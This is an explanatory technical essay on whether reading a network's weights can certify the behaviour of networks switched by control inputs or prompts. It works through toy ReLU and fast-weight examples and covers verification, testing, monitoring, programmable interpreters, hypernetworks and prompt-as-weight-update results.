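# Whether inspecting a neural network's weights can certify behaviour that prompts or control inputs switch

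## What it would mean to certify a network that its input can switch

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the numbers in those steps that are learned during training. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but the network's behaviour can still vary a great deal, because part of its input may determine how it processes the rest. For example, a language model can translate a paragraph under one instruction and summarise it under another, using the same weights. Anyone auditing such a network therefore has to ask whether examining the weights can establish how it will behave under every instruction it might receive.

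In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had a language model read the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. The model found and repaired most of the faults they had planted, but they concluded that this method cannot yet certify a network as correct. How discouraging that is depends on what "certify" means, and the word needs careful definition when an input can switch the network's behaviour.

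### Weights, layers and control inputs

Networks process their input in layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by three things: a matrix of weights, a list of constants called biases, and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the biases, applies the activation function to the result and passes it on to the next layer. Training sets the biases too, so "weights" will cover both from here on. A popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

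ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU lets a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit consists of one weighted sum with its bias and its ReLU. It is on when the sum is positive and off otherwise.

We can split the input in two and write the network as f(x, c), with the weights fixed inside f. The control input c selects which function the network applies to the data input x. In the translation case, x is the paragraph and c is the instruction, and a prompt of this sort is one kind of control input. Fixing c leaves a function of x alone, which we call the effective function for that c. In this sense, a switchable network is a family of functions stored in one set of weights.

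Instructions are easier to separate from the material they apply to in theory than in a language model. The model receives a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and its context is everything it has received before it produces the next token. Nothing in the standard architecture marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on, so anyone making a claim about the model has to decide which are which.

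### What a certificate has to cover

A specification is an exact statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put the usual verification problem in one line: if the input x belongs to a set X, then f(x) belongs to a set Y. For a switchable network the claim needs a second "every":

for every c in the control set and every x in the data range, f(x, c) meets the specification.

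The control set contains the control inputs that the claim covers. A single pair (x, c) that violates the specification is a counterexample and disproves the claim. A certificate is either a checkable proof of the claim or a weaker but still useful probability bound with its assumptions stated, for example that at most one in a thousand prompts from a named source leads to a violation.

If the input x and the control input c are joined into one longer input, the claim takes the form that Liu and colleagues study. The difficulty comes from the size of the control set. Albarghouthi (2021), *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder. Five of its inputs describe speeds, angles and distance, and the sixth is the action it chose last time, which is close to being a control input. One specification requires the score for doing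 nothing to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is flying fast (the network takes the action with the lowest score). The specification doesn't restrict the previous action, so it covers all five possibilities. By contrast, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts.

Certification also requires someone to write a specification, and the certificate guarantees only what that specification states. For a switchable network, the specification will often depend on c, since the right output under "translate" is the wrong one under "summarise". Nobody has a mathematical definition of a correct translation. Albarghouthi accepts that proving full correctness is unrealistic for tasks like this and turns to narrower properties that people can state, such as that an image's label stays the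 same when the image changes slightly. Even so, he agrees with researchers who think that writing a specification is harder than verifying that a network meets it.

### A network with two units

A very small network shows most of what can happen. It has one data input, one control input and two ReLU units, A and B, whose outputs it adds:

y = ReLU(x − 10c) + ReLU(−x − 10 + 10c), with x between −5 and 5.

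Nine numbers define the network: the weights 1 and −10 into unit A, the weights −1 and 10 into unit B, the biases 0 and −10, and an output layer with weights 1 and 1 and bias 0. When c is fixed, its contribution to each unit is constant, so c in effect sets the biases, to −10c for A and −10 + 10c for B. The network switches only because a large enough shift in a unit's bias holds that unit on or off across the whole data range.

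| Control input | Unit A gives | Unit B gives | Effective function | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | ReLU(x) | 0 | ReLU(x) | 0 to 5 |
| c = 1 | 0 | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(−x) | 0 to 5 |
| c = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 everywhere | 0 |
| c = −1 | x + 10 | 0 | x + 10 | 5 to 15 |

At c = 0 the network keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. At c = 1 it sets positive numbers to zero and flips the sign of negative ones. At c = 0.5 it outputs zero for every x, though someone who had seen only the other two settings might expect a blend of them.

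One possible specification is that y lies between 0 and 5. It holds for every c from 0 to 1, because there the two units are never both on and neither can exceed 5. It fails at c = −1, where x = 0 gives y = 10. It also fails as soon as c leaves the interval on either side. For example, c = −0.01 with x = 5 gives y = 5.1, and so does c = 1.01 with x = −5. With the same nine numbers, the network meets the specification if the control set is the interval from 0 to 1 and fails it if the set extends slightly further, so whether the network is safe can't be answered until the control set is specified.

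### Four activities that are easy to confuse

*Weight inspection* means drawing conclusions about a network from its weights without running it on inputs. The inspector uses the weights and the architecture (how many layers, how wide, how connected), and the conclusions can range from a hunch to a theorem, depending on the argument. In the two-unit network, an inspector would notice that unit A multiplies c by −10, and see that making c more negative raises the output without limit.

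In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout, together with the rules of the game, and forbade them to run the network. Each model translated the weights into a program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. This is an impressive result for weight inspection, but the evidence that the translations are right came from running the network and comparing moves, and it doesn't cover the untried states. The network was also unusually tidy, because a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had written its weights directly to carry out a plan, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Astra was also one of the two models that translated the network, though the other, Claude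 Opus 5.5, did just as well.

Inspection can also be statistical. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) trained a network to predict from other networks' weights which of 1,000 kinds of image each had learned to recognise. It was right 71.3% of the time, far above the one-in-a-thousand rate expected by chance but far too unreliable for certification. Atkinson then scrambled the order of the units in one layer without rearranging their connections to match, which should wreck a network's behaviour while leaving its weights looking much the same. The predictor still did far better than chance, so its predictions evidently depended in part on how the weights looked, regardless of what they computed.

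*Formal verification* takes the weights, the architecture and a mathematical specification, and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". People confuse it with weight inspection because it also reads the weights, in a loose sense, but a verifier has to account for every input in the stated set. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does. A sound method can still fail to confirm a true property, usually because it saves time by using estimates that are too loose. For certification, that error is better than certifying a network that violates its specification.

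*Testing* runs the network on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the ones wanted. A wrong output proves that the network can fail, but a clean run shows only that it works on the inputs tried, unless the tester tried every possible input or sampled them in a way that supports a probability bound. On the two-unit network, a tester could even set c = −1, try x = −5, get y = 5 and record a pass, although every other x fails at that setting.

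Nusrat and Nusrat describe how a more realistic test set can fail to expose a faulty network. If, in the training cases for their screening task, every request that breaks the dose limit for the jaw also breaks the limit on the hottest spot in the target, a network can learn to check only the hot spot. It will pass every test drawn from the same pool of cases but miss a patient whose request breaks only the jaw limit.

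*Run-time monitoring* happens after deployment, using the network's actual inputs, outputs and sometimes internal values as it works. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) contrasts it with verification, which checks whether any input in a region could lead to an undesired output, while a monitor checks whether one actual run broke a property. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out two difficulties. The monitor of a car's camera system has no access to the truth about what is on the road, so it must detect errors indirectly. It also needs time to raise an alarm after an error, and the car keeps moving during that time.

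One indirect method they describe records which units are on and which are off for every training example, and raises an alarm when an input produces a pattern it has not recorded. Suppose the training examples for the two-unit network use c = 0 and c = 1. The recorded patterns are then "A on, B off", "A off, B on" and "both off". At c = −1, unit A is on and unit B is off for every x. That pattern has already been recorded, so the monitor raises no alarm even when y reaches 15. A cruder monitor that just checks whether y exceeds 5 would catch every violation, because this specification is a simple test on the output. Few properties that people want from a language model can be checked that way.

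### The case for auditing weights, and the gap in it

Testing and monitoring cover only inputs that somebody tried or that happened to turn up. Atkinson argues that a network's weights, together with its architecture, "fully specify its behavior over all possible input distributions". If a network responds in some special way to a rare combination of inputs, that response has to come from the weights, even if nobody ever finds the combination. Atkinson suggests that reading weights could therefore complement interpretability tools that rely on a particular dataset, since those tools can miss behaviour that only an unusual input brings out. The argument also applies to control inputs, because the weights determine f(x, c) for every c, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

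This is correct, except that the behaviour depends on the arithmetic as well as the weights and architecture. Textbook definitions use exact real numbers, but computers round, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs at different precisions. Liu and colleagues leave rounding out of their survey. If a specification sets a strict limit, such as y at most 5, a proof about the exact function does not automatically apply to the rounded one.

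Even if the weights determine an answer, we may be unable to work it out. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer.

Bollig gives two example networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. In the first, the weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and a few lines of algebra show that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It maps (3, 2) to 3.049 and (4, 9) to 9.026, so it looks like an approximation of the same function. But its output layer has only positive weights and a bias of 0.07, and ReLU units never output negative numbers, so the output can never fall below 0.07. For the input (−5, −5) it gives 0.07, where the true maximum is −5. Here a one-line argument from the weights is clearly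 better than sampling, but it works because the network has only three units and a lucky pattern of signs.

Bollig proves that an algorithm can, in principle, always decide whether a network of ReLU units meets a specification made of linear inequalities. His translation into logic gives each unit two cases: its sum is at most zero and it outputs zero, or its sum is positive and it outputs the sum. Two units allow at most four combinations of these cases. The smallest networks in Nusrat and Nusrat's study have 32 hidden units, which allow up to about 4.3 billion combinations, and those networks are tiny. Practical verifiers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but Nusrat and Nusrat note that the computation required still grows quickly with network size.

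People who know the field well are not confident that cleverness will close the gap either. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle consisting of a complete network, weights included, that output 0 for almost every input. The puzzle's makers admit in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* that they were not sure anyone could solve it. *Predicting a network without running*, by jamesrahenry, describes a contest that offers prize money for a much more modest task, estimating a random network's average outputs from its weights with too little compute for brute-force sampling.

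A control input makes this harder because the inspector has to understand a family of functions, one for each value of the input. In the two-unit network, two visible numbers, −10 and 10, determine the whole effect of c. But in a language model the prompt passes through the same weights as everything else, so the inspector must trace an instruction's effect through every layer.

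## Gated and programmable networks with fixed weights

In the two-unit network, the control input worked by addition, shifting each unit's bias until the unit stayed on or off. Many larger networks switch by multiplication instead, a method engineers call gating. One signal multiplies another, so the size of the first determines how much of the second gets through.

### Gates, masks and routers

The simplest gate is a number g between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal h:

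y = g · h, with g = σ(8c − 4)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At c = 0 the gate is at 0.018 and hardly any of h gets through. At c = 1 it is at 0.982 and nearly all of h does. From the weights 8 and −4, an inspector can work out which way c has to move to open the gate and how far it opens for any range of c. The inspector can also see that the gate never fully closes, so if h reaches 1,000, about 18 still gets through at c = 0. But the inspector can't tell from the weights what c will be on a given occasion, so they can't tell whether h will matter.

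A mask assigns each unit a gate of exactly 0 or 1, and a 0 removes the unit from the computation. Suppose a layer has 20 units. If the network's weights store ten masks, one for each of ten tasks, and the control input only selects among them, an inspector can study each of the ten reduced networks. If the control input is the mask itself, there are 2^20 possible masks, just over a million, and the weights don't show which ones will be used. Studying the network with every unit present can miss behaviour that a mask produces. For example, two units might both output 50 for some input and enter the final sum with weights 1 and −1, so that they cancel. A mask that removes only the second unit then changes the output from 0 to 50.

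Mixture-of-experts networks gate whole subnetworks, called experts. In the usual design for language models, a small component called the router scores every expert for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportions that depend on the scores. If four experts score 2, 1, 0.1 and −1 and the layer keeps the top two, a softmax over those two scores gives proportions of e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 for the first expert and 0.27 for the second.

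An inspector has every expert's weights and the router's scoring rule, but which experts run also depends on the input. It is hard to find out which prompts activate a given expert because the router bases its scores on the token's internal representation, which earlier layers have computed from the whole context. A layer that uses two of eight experts has 28 possible pairs, and 32 such layers give about 2 × 10^46 routes for a single token. Many of those routes may be impossible, but ruling one out requires analysing the router and everything before it. If two experts are almost tied for the last selected place, a tiny change in the prompt can also swap one for the other and change the output abruptly.

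### Supplying a network's weights as an input

Gates, masks and routers select among parts already stored in the weights. A group of Italian researchers instead designed networks in which the control input describes the function to be computed. Donnarumma (2009) proposed the architecture in a doctoral thesis, *A Model for Programmability and Virtuality in Dynamical Neural Networks*, and Donnarumma, Prevete and Trautteur (2012) developed and tested it in *Programming in the brain*. They were interested in neuroscience. Some brain areas switch between tasks too quickly for learning to explain the change, so perhaps fixed wiring can do several jobs.

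A programmable neural network has fixed weights and an extra set of "programming" inputs. When those inputs encode the weights of another network from a specified class, the fixed network behaves like that other network. The fixed network is the *interpreter* and the code is the *program*, much as a computer runs different software on the same hardware.

The construction starts from an ordinary recurrent network, one whose neurons feed their outputs back to each other:

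τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + σ( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ + θᵢ + Iᵢ )

Neuron i has output yᵢ, bias θᵢ and external input Iᵢ, and τᵢ sets how slowly yᵢ changes. The connection from neuron j to neuron i has weight wᵢⱼ, so it multiplies a changing signal by a stored number. At every moment, yᵢ moves towards the value σ gives.

To make the network programmable, the designer hands each of these multiplications to a small subnetwork. The number that used to be stored as wᵢⱼ can then arrive as a signal. It may seem odd that fixed weights could multiply two signals, since an ordinary connection only multiplies a signal by a constant. An identity from school algebra shows how:

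ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

A network with fixed weights can multiply two inputs, a and b. It forms their sum with weights 1 and 1 and their difference with weights 1 and −1, squares each result with a squaring unit, and combines the squares with weights 1/4 and −1/4. For a = 3 and b = 2, the sum is 5 and the difference is 1, so the output is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The same weights give 35 for 7 and 5.

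Standard units such as ReLUs can approximate squaring with a chain of straight segments that follows the curve z². If the segments join every 0.1 along the axis, the chain is never more than 0.0025 above the curve, and the resulting product of a and b is off by at most 0.000625 when both are between 0 and 1.

Donnarumma, Prevete and Trautteur took another route to the same end. They used an evolutionary search to find a subnetwork of three neurons whose last neuron settles near the product of its two inputs, provided both lie between 0 and 1. Weights often lie outside that range, so they have to be rescaled. De Giorgio (2013), in *Learning and Neural Encoding of Multiple Behaviors*, a thesis that works through the 2012 construction, explains the method. The designer chooses a lowest and a highest weight, min and max, and codes each weight as a number between 0 and 1:

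pᵢⱼ = (wᵢⱼ − min) / (max − min)

Two fixed paths then replace each connection, a direct one with weight min and one through the multiplier with weight max − min. The equation becomes

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + σ( Σⱼ [ min · yⱼ + (max − min) · mul(pᵢⱼ, yⱼ) ] + θᵢ + Iᵢ )

where mul stands for the multiplier. If the multiplier is exact, the bracket equals wᵢⱼ yⱼ and the neuron behaves as it did before. But wᵢⱼ is no longer among the network's weights. It arrives from outside, coded as pᵢⱼ, and the designer can treat the biases and the weights on outside inputs in the same way. The cost is size, since every programmable number needs its own multiplier. The interpreter for two-neuron networks had 20 neurons and the one for five-neuron networks had 95.

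The smallest example in the 2012 work has a single original neuron, connected to itself, with min = 0.5 and max = 8.5. When the connection's weight is below 4, the neuron settles at one level for a given outside input, wherever it started. Above 4, some outside inputs allow two stable levels, and the neuron's starting point determines which one it reaches, so it has a simple memory. The interpreter had no memory with p = 0.19, which codes a weight of about 2, but did with p = 0.81, which codes a weight of about 7. Someone inspecting the interpreter's weights without knowing p couldn't tell whether it would have this memory.

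De Giorgio describes a test in which a single interpreter imitated eight two-neuron networks that behave differently from each other. It reproduced the right number of stable states for all eight, at nearly the right values. Three of the networks can also oscillate, but the oscillation seems to have disappeared in two of those three imitations.

The multipliers also need to run faster than the neurons they serve, because a multiplier's output takes time to settle. In tests on random networks, the interpreter tracked the originals well when its multipliers ran 10 or 100 times faster, though it was slightly less accurate with five neurons than with two. If the speeds are too similar, the multipliers disturb the rest of the network in unexpected ways.

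Because of these errors, a proof about a small network with known weights doesn't automatically certify an interpreter that runs a code for those weights. Applying the proof to the interpreter requires bounding the difference between the two. In *Learning programs is better than learning dynamics*, Donnarumma, Prevete and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that this is difficult for large networks.

### Tests on robots and rule-switching

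Montone, Donnarumma and Prevete, in *A Robotic Scenario for Programmable Fixed-Weight Neural Networks Exhibiting Multiple Behaviors* (2011), split the controller of a simulated robot into two recurrent networks: a program module that sends out codes, and an interpreter module with fixed weights that switches behaviour in response. They suggested that such a robot could acquire new behaviours by training the program module alone.

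In *A Programmer-Interpreter Neural Network Architecture for Prefrontal Cognitive Control*, Donnarumma, Prevete and colleagues (2015) applied the scheme to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps people follow rules and pursue goals. In their model, this region sends programs to the areas that produce movement. They tested the model on the 1-2-AX task, a standard exercise where digits and letters appear one after another. The target is an A followed by an X if the latest digit was a 1, and a B followed by a Y if it was a 2. The digit is a control input because it changes the correct response to the same letters. They reported that the architecture was robust on this task and that designers could stack it in layers, though the task is a modest test of switching because it has only two rules.

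The 2016 paper includes a harder test and a direct comparison with ordinary learning. A robot goes through three T-junctions in a row in a maze, and each of the eight possible sequences of turns leads to a different goal. An upper interpreter issues one of two commands, "follow the left wall" or "follow the right wall", and can change the command at each junction. A lower interpreter converts the command and the sonar readings into speeds.

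The researchers first trained the upper part on idealised signals and compared it with an ordinary recurrent network. An evolutionary search adjusted 24 numbers for each network. These were the ordinary network's weights, but in the programmable network they determined the programs while the interpreter's weights stayed fixed. Each design had 20 runs on a maze with one corridor length and 20 on a set of three lengths.

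| Share of runs that learned | Programmable, one length | Ordinary, one length | Programmable, three lengths | Ordinary, three lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 5 of 8 tasks | 100% | 85% | 100% | 70% |
| at least 7 of 8 tasks | 100% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| all 8 tasks | 40% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The programmable network also needed fewer search steps, about 6,200 on average for one corridor length, while the ordinary network always reached the limit of 20,000. The best programmable network trained on three lengths completed all eight tasks in mazes with two corridor lengths not used in its training, while the best ordinary network completed five.

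The comparison wasn't quite even. The programmable network could learn the tasks one at a time, because finding a new program doesn't overwrite an old one. When the ordinary network was trained that way, it forgot every task but the last. The interpreter also had a structure designed for the purpose, which the ordinary network lacked. The table supports the claim that, at this tiny scale, searching for programs was easier than searching for weights that produce all the behaviours at once, but it doesn't support a general conclusion about fixed interpreters.

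The complete robot's lower interpreter had 39 neurons, and each of its programs consisted of 12 numbers. The simulated robot reached the right goal without crashing in 94% to 100% of trials, depending on corridor length. Donnarumma and colleagues then added random errors to the learned numbers in the maze with medium corridors. The success rate was 98% with errors of 10%, 77% with errors of 15% and 68% with errors of 20%. Small changes to a working program can therefore make it fail, so checking only the trained programs doesn't show how the network behaves with similar ones.

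### What an auditor can learn from an interpreter

The left-wall and right-wall programs run on the same 39 neurons with the same weights. An inspector could find the parts of the network that multiply signals from the programming lines by signals from the neurons and sensors, but could not tell from the weights which wall the robot will follow. Adding a third program would leave the interpreter's weights unchanged, so comparing them before and after would not reveal the new behaviour.

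The auditor could also ask to see the program module, which supplies the codes. Donnarumma and colleagues leave open where a brain would store its programs, but suspect that changeable connections in other networks are involved. If the audited system includes the program module, and the auditor can show that the module sends only eight codes, the audit reduces to examining eight networks with known weights. The auditor has no such list of codes if the programs come from users, as prompts do.

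A designer can also put a program into the weights themselves. *A 'programming' framework for recurrent neural networks* (Beiran, Spencer-Salmon and Rajan, 2023) describes a method by Kim and Bassett that starts from a recurrent network with fixed random connections and calculates the remaining weights in one step to produce a chosen behaviour. Kim and Bassett used it to build logic gates and a game of ping-pong. An auditor who has the weights of such a network also has the program, even if it is hard to read, whereas the weights of the Italian group's interpreter contain only the mechanism that runs the program.

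However, the interpreter still limits what any program can do, and an inspector can find that limit in its weights. In the one-neuron example, min and max − min are fixed weights, so the inspector can read off 0.5 and 8. With p between 0 and 1, the self-connection must therefore lie between 0.5 and 8.5. If the designers had chosen a maximum of 3.5, the self-connection could never exceed 4, and with an exact multiplier no program could give the neuron a memory. Inspecting the weights would certify this for every program, but only if p stayed in its range, since a signal of 2 on the programming line would code a weight of 6.5.

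The number of neurons is another limit. Donnarumma and colleagues point out that an interpreter can only imitate networks up to a fixed size, and that errors in its multipliers may keep it from running some programs even within that size.

These limits help certify properties that every program in the class shares. For example, one neuron's output sets the robot's forward speed, and σ keeps that output between 0 and 1, so the robot has a top speed under any program. But studying the upper interpreter alone cannot show that the robot will never go to the eighth goal. The interpreter can run a program that takes the robot there, because its designers wanted the robot to reach all eight goals.

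Larger interpreters make the limits less useful. De Giorgio cites a theorem that recurrent networks of this type, with enough neurons, can approximate the path of any continuous dynamical system as closely as desired. So an interpreter large enough to run many useful programs can probably also run many harmful ones. For some idealised language models, theorists have proved that a suitable prompt can make one fixed network compute any computable function.

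## Hypernetworks, fast weights and prompts that act as weight changes

The programmable interpreters received another network's weights as input signals. A trained network can also generate weights itself, from an instruction or from the text it is reading, and use them immediately. These weights exist only while the system runs, so an auditor who opens the stored file finds the numbers that generate them, but not the weights that will process the data.

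### Networks that generate other networks

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, called the main network. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a hypernetwork g turns a control input z into weights θ(z) = g(z), and the main network applies those weights to the data input x. Training adjusts only g.

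Suppose the main network computes y = θ(z) · x with a single weight θ(z), which the hypernetwork sets to 2z − 1. At z = 1 the network returns x, at z = 0 it flips the sign of x, and at z = 0.5 it outputs zero for every x. The only stored numbers, 2 and −1, are enough to show that θ stays between −1 and 1 when z stays between 0 and 1, so y never exceeds x in magnitude.

*Hypernetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the name and tried the idea on networks of practical size. In one experiment, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters took a list of four numbers and generated all 12,544 weights for one layer of a network that recognised handwritten digits. The resulting network got 99.24% of test images right, compared with 99.28% for one with ordinary weights.

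This hypernetwork was linear, so each generated weight is a constant plus a weighted sum of the four numbers. The layers it can generate form a four-dimensional flat surface in a space of 12,544 dimensions, so an auditor could describe all of them. An auditor wouldn't need to do so in this experiment, because training also fixed the four numbers. The hypernetwork stored the layer compactly, and anyone could generate the layer once and then audit an ordinary network.

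In their recurrent version, inputs can switch the main network's weights. At each step, the hypernetwork takes the current input and the main network's previous state, and generates the weights for that step. If the network processes a 1,000-character text one character at a time, it uses 1,000 sets of weights. Generating whole matrices took too much memory, so Ha and colleagues mostly kept a fixed matrix and generated one multiplier for each row. This is gating again, and it makes inspection easier because the proportions among the weights in a row never change, although the row as a whole can grow, shrink or change sign.

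Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues needed a classifier that works with whichever measurements are available, as when a doctor orders tests one at a time until the budget runs out. Twenty possible measurements give over a million subsets, too many to train a separate classifier for each. They instead used a hypernetwork that generates the classifier for a given subset on demand, including subsets that did not appear in training. Most of these possible classifiers have not been tested, and most will never be generated.

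### Weights rewritten at every step

The idea of one network changing another's weights is older than the word "hypernetwork". Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and 1992. In his design, a slow network, whose weights stay fixed after training, rewrites the weights of a fast network as each new input arrives.

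The obvious difficulty is size. A matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, far too many for a network to output at every step. Schmidhuber's 1992 design has the slow network output two lists of 1,000 numbers and multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other. The resulting matrix is called an outer product. In its basic form, the system computes a key k, a value v and a query q from each input x(t), using three matrices of slow weights:

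k(t) = W_K x(t),  v(t) = W_V x(t),  q(t) = W_Q x(t)

It then updates the fast weights and uses them:

W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

y(t) = W(t)q(t)

The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, so v(t)k(t)ᵀ is the outer product. The matrix W works as a memory. Each step stores a value under a key, and a query retrieves the stored values in proportion to how well it matches their keys. (Many versions also pass the keys and queries through an activation function.)

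A two-dimensional example shows how completely the context can control the result. Each input is a pair (a, b), which the slow weights turn into the key (a, 0), the value (b, 2b) and the query (b, 0). W starts at zero. The last input is always (0, 1). Its key is (0, 0), so it writes nothing to W, and its query is (1, 0).

| Context | Rows of W after the context | Output for the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
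| (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) | (−1, −2) |

The twelve slow weights and the query are identical in both cases, but the outputs have opposite signs. An inspector therefore can't determine the output's sign from the slow weights alone, but can determine that the second output is always twice the first, because every value the network can write has that form. The inspector can also see that nothing limits the output's size. If the context contains ten copies of (1, 1), the output is (10, 20).

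Many newer designs replace simple addition with the delta rule:

W(t) = W(t−1) + η(t)[v(t) − W(t−1)k(t)]k(t)ᵀ

The product W(t−1)k(t) is what the memory currently returns for the new key. The delta rule subtracts this from the new value and writes the difference, scaled by a learning rate η(t) that the network can compute from the input. Suppose the context is (1, 1) followed by (1, −1), with η = 1. Under simple addition, the two writes cancel and the output is (0, 0). Under the delta rule, the memory returns (1, 2) when the second input arrives, the rule writes the difference (−2, −4), and the output is (−1, −2), so the later value has replaced the earlier one. Ten copies of (1, 1) give (1, 2), the same as one copy.

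So an auditor needs the update rule as well as the slow weights, and the rule also affects what the auditor can prove. Irie and Gershman list several designs that shrink the old matrix before each write, including RetNet, which multiplies it by a fixed number λ. If λ is 0.9 in the example and all inputs lie between −1 and 1, the first output cannot exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, however long the context is. In another design, Mamba2, the network computes λ from the input, so a similar bound would require proving that λ always stays below some number less than 1.

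Irie and Gershman also show that the delta rule is one step of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, on the error ½‖v − Wk‖². The layer therefore trains its fast weights on the text it is processing. Test-time-training layers extend this principle, and their fast weights can form a small multi-layer network. An auditor can save a snapshot of the fast weights at any moment, but it will be out of date after the next update.

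Fast weights are closely related to attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different tokens. An attention layer also computes keys, values and queries. It compares the current query with every key so far, converts the scores into proportions with a softmax, and outputs the average of the values in those proportions. If we leave out the softmax and collect the keys and values as the columns of two matrices K and V, the output is

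y = V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q

The product VKᵀ is the sum of all the outer products vkᵀ, which is the fast-weight matrix W. Linear attention, which omits the softmax, is therefore the same computation as Schmidhuber's additive rule and compresses the whole context into a matrix of fixed size. This regrouping doesn't work with a softmax, so an ordinary language model keeps the keys and values of every token in its context. Irie and Gershman report that the original linear version performs much worse in practice, so researchers have worked on better update rules.

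### A prompt as a change of weights

Most language models are transformers, built from blocks in which an attention layer feeds a small network of ordinary layers. Their weights stay fixed while they run, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a prompt has exactly the same effect on such a block as a particular change to its weights.

Let W be the first weight matrix after the attention layer. For a given token, let a be the attention layer's output without the context and a_C its output with the context. We want a change ΔW that makes the first output do the work of the second, so that (W + ΔW)a = W a_C. The following choice does it:

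ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², we get

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a_C − a) = W a_C.

The rest of the block receives the same numbers as before, so it produces the same output. ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. The formula requires a to be nonzero. Dherin and colleagues also show that ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change that achieves the match.

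In the formula, a and a_C belong to one token. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, and the context moves one token's attention output from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The formula gives a patched matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which correctly sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose the same context also moves a second token's output from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The patched matrix leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the second token needs its own patch.

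The simple formula also leaves out the skip connection in each transformer block, which carries numbers past the weight matrices, so a patch to W alone can't account for everything the context changes. Innocenti and Achour (2025, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*) handle this by also changing a bias, and extend the result to any token in any block, including the normalisation steps real models use. Their proof covers one step of generation.

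*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the equivalence to the designs behind models such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon, including mixtures of experts. The method runs the model with its full context, records the output of every block, and then computes patches for each block in order that reproduce those outputs without the context. In one test, the researchers asked a small Gemma model for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same token as the original at every step without receiving the request. The equivalence is mathematically exact, but rounding in a coarser 16-bit format reduced agreement to 87.5% of tokens. Switching to a more stable patch restored full agreement.

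Computing the patch requires running the model with the prompt, so an auditor can't read the effect of an untried prompt off a weight matrix. Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed the patch for every token, and they note that infinitely many other patches would produce the same outputs. They also caution that the equivalence doesn't show that the model carries out any such update internally.

The result is also too general to distinguish a safe network from a dangerous one. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, even the random weights a network has before training. They also show that the patches for longer and longer contexts can be written as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that the same is true of any sequence of additive changes. Their better evidence for something like learning comes from an experiment on simple regression problems, where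 the patches reduced the error much as training on the same examples did and pointed in similar directions. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that, for a given token, an edit to the weights could have had the same effect on a block as the prompt did, so keeping the weights fixed does not prevent changes in behaviour.

For linear attention the result is stronger. Dherin and colleagues show that the patch then splits into three factors:

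ΔW = W · (Σ vkᵀ) · (qaᵀ / ‖a‖²)

The middle factor is the fast-weight matrix that the context has written, and it doesn't depend on the token being processed. An auditor could save this matrix and have everything the context contributes to the layer. With a softmax, there is generally no such matrix, and the best available substitute is an approximation. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes how to combine the patches for many example tokens into a single "thought patch" that fits them as closely as possible. Dherin and colleagues tested this kind of patch on a one-layer transformer, using up to 100 example queries, and found that it worked increasingly well on held-out queries. An auditor could store and study such a patch, but a proof would also need a bound on the error, as with the imperfect interpreters.

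### Systems that turn text into weights

Some recent systems convert an instruction into weights and keep them. In *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026), a developer describes a small task in ordinary English, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. A compiler built from language models with 4 billion weights turns the description into a program for a smaller model, the interpreter, whose own 0.6 billion weights never change.

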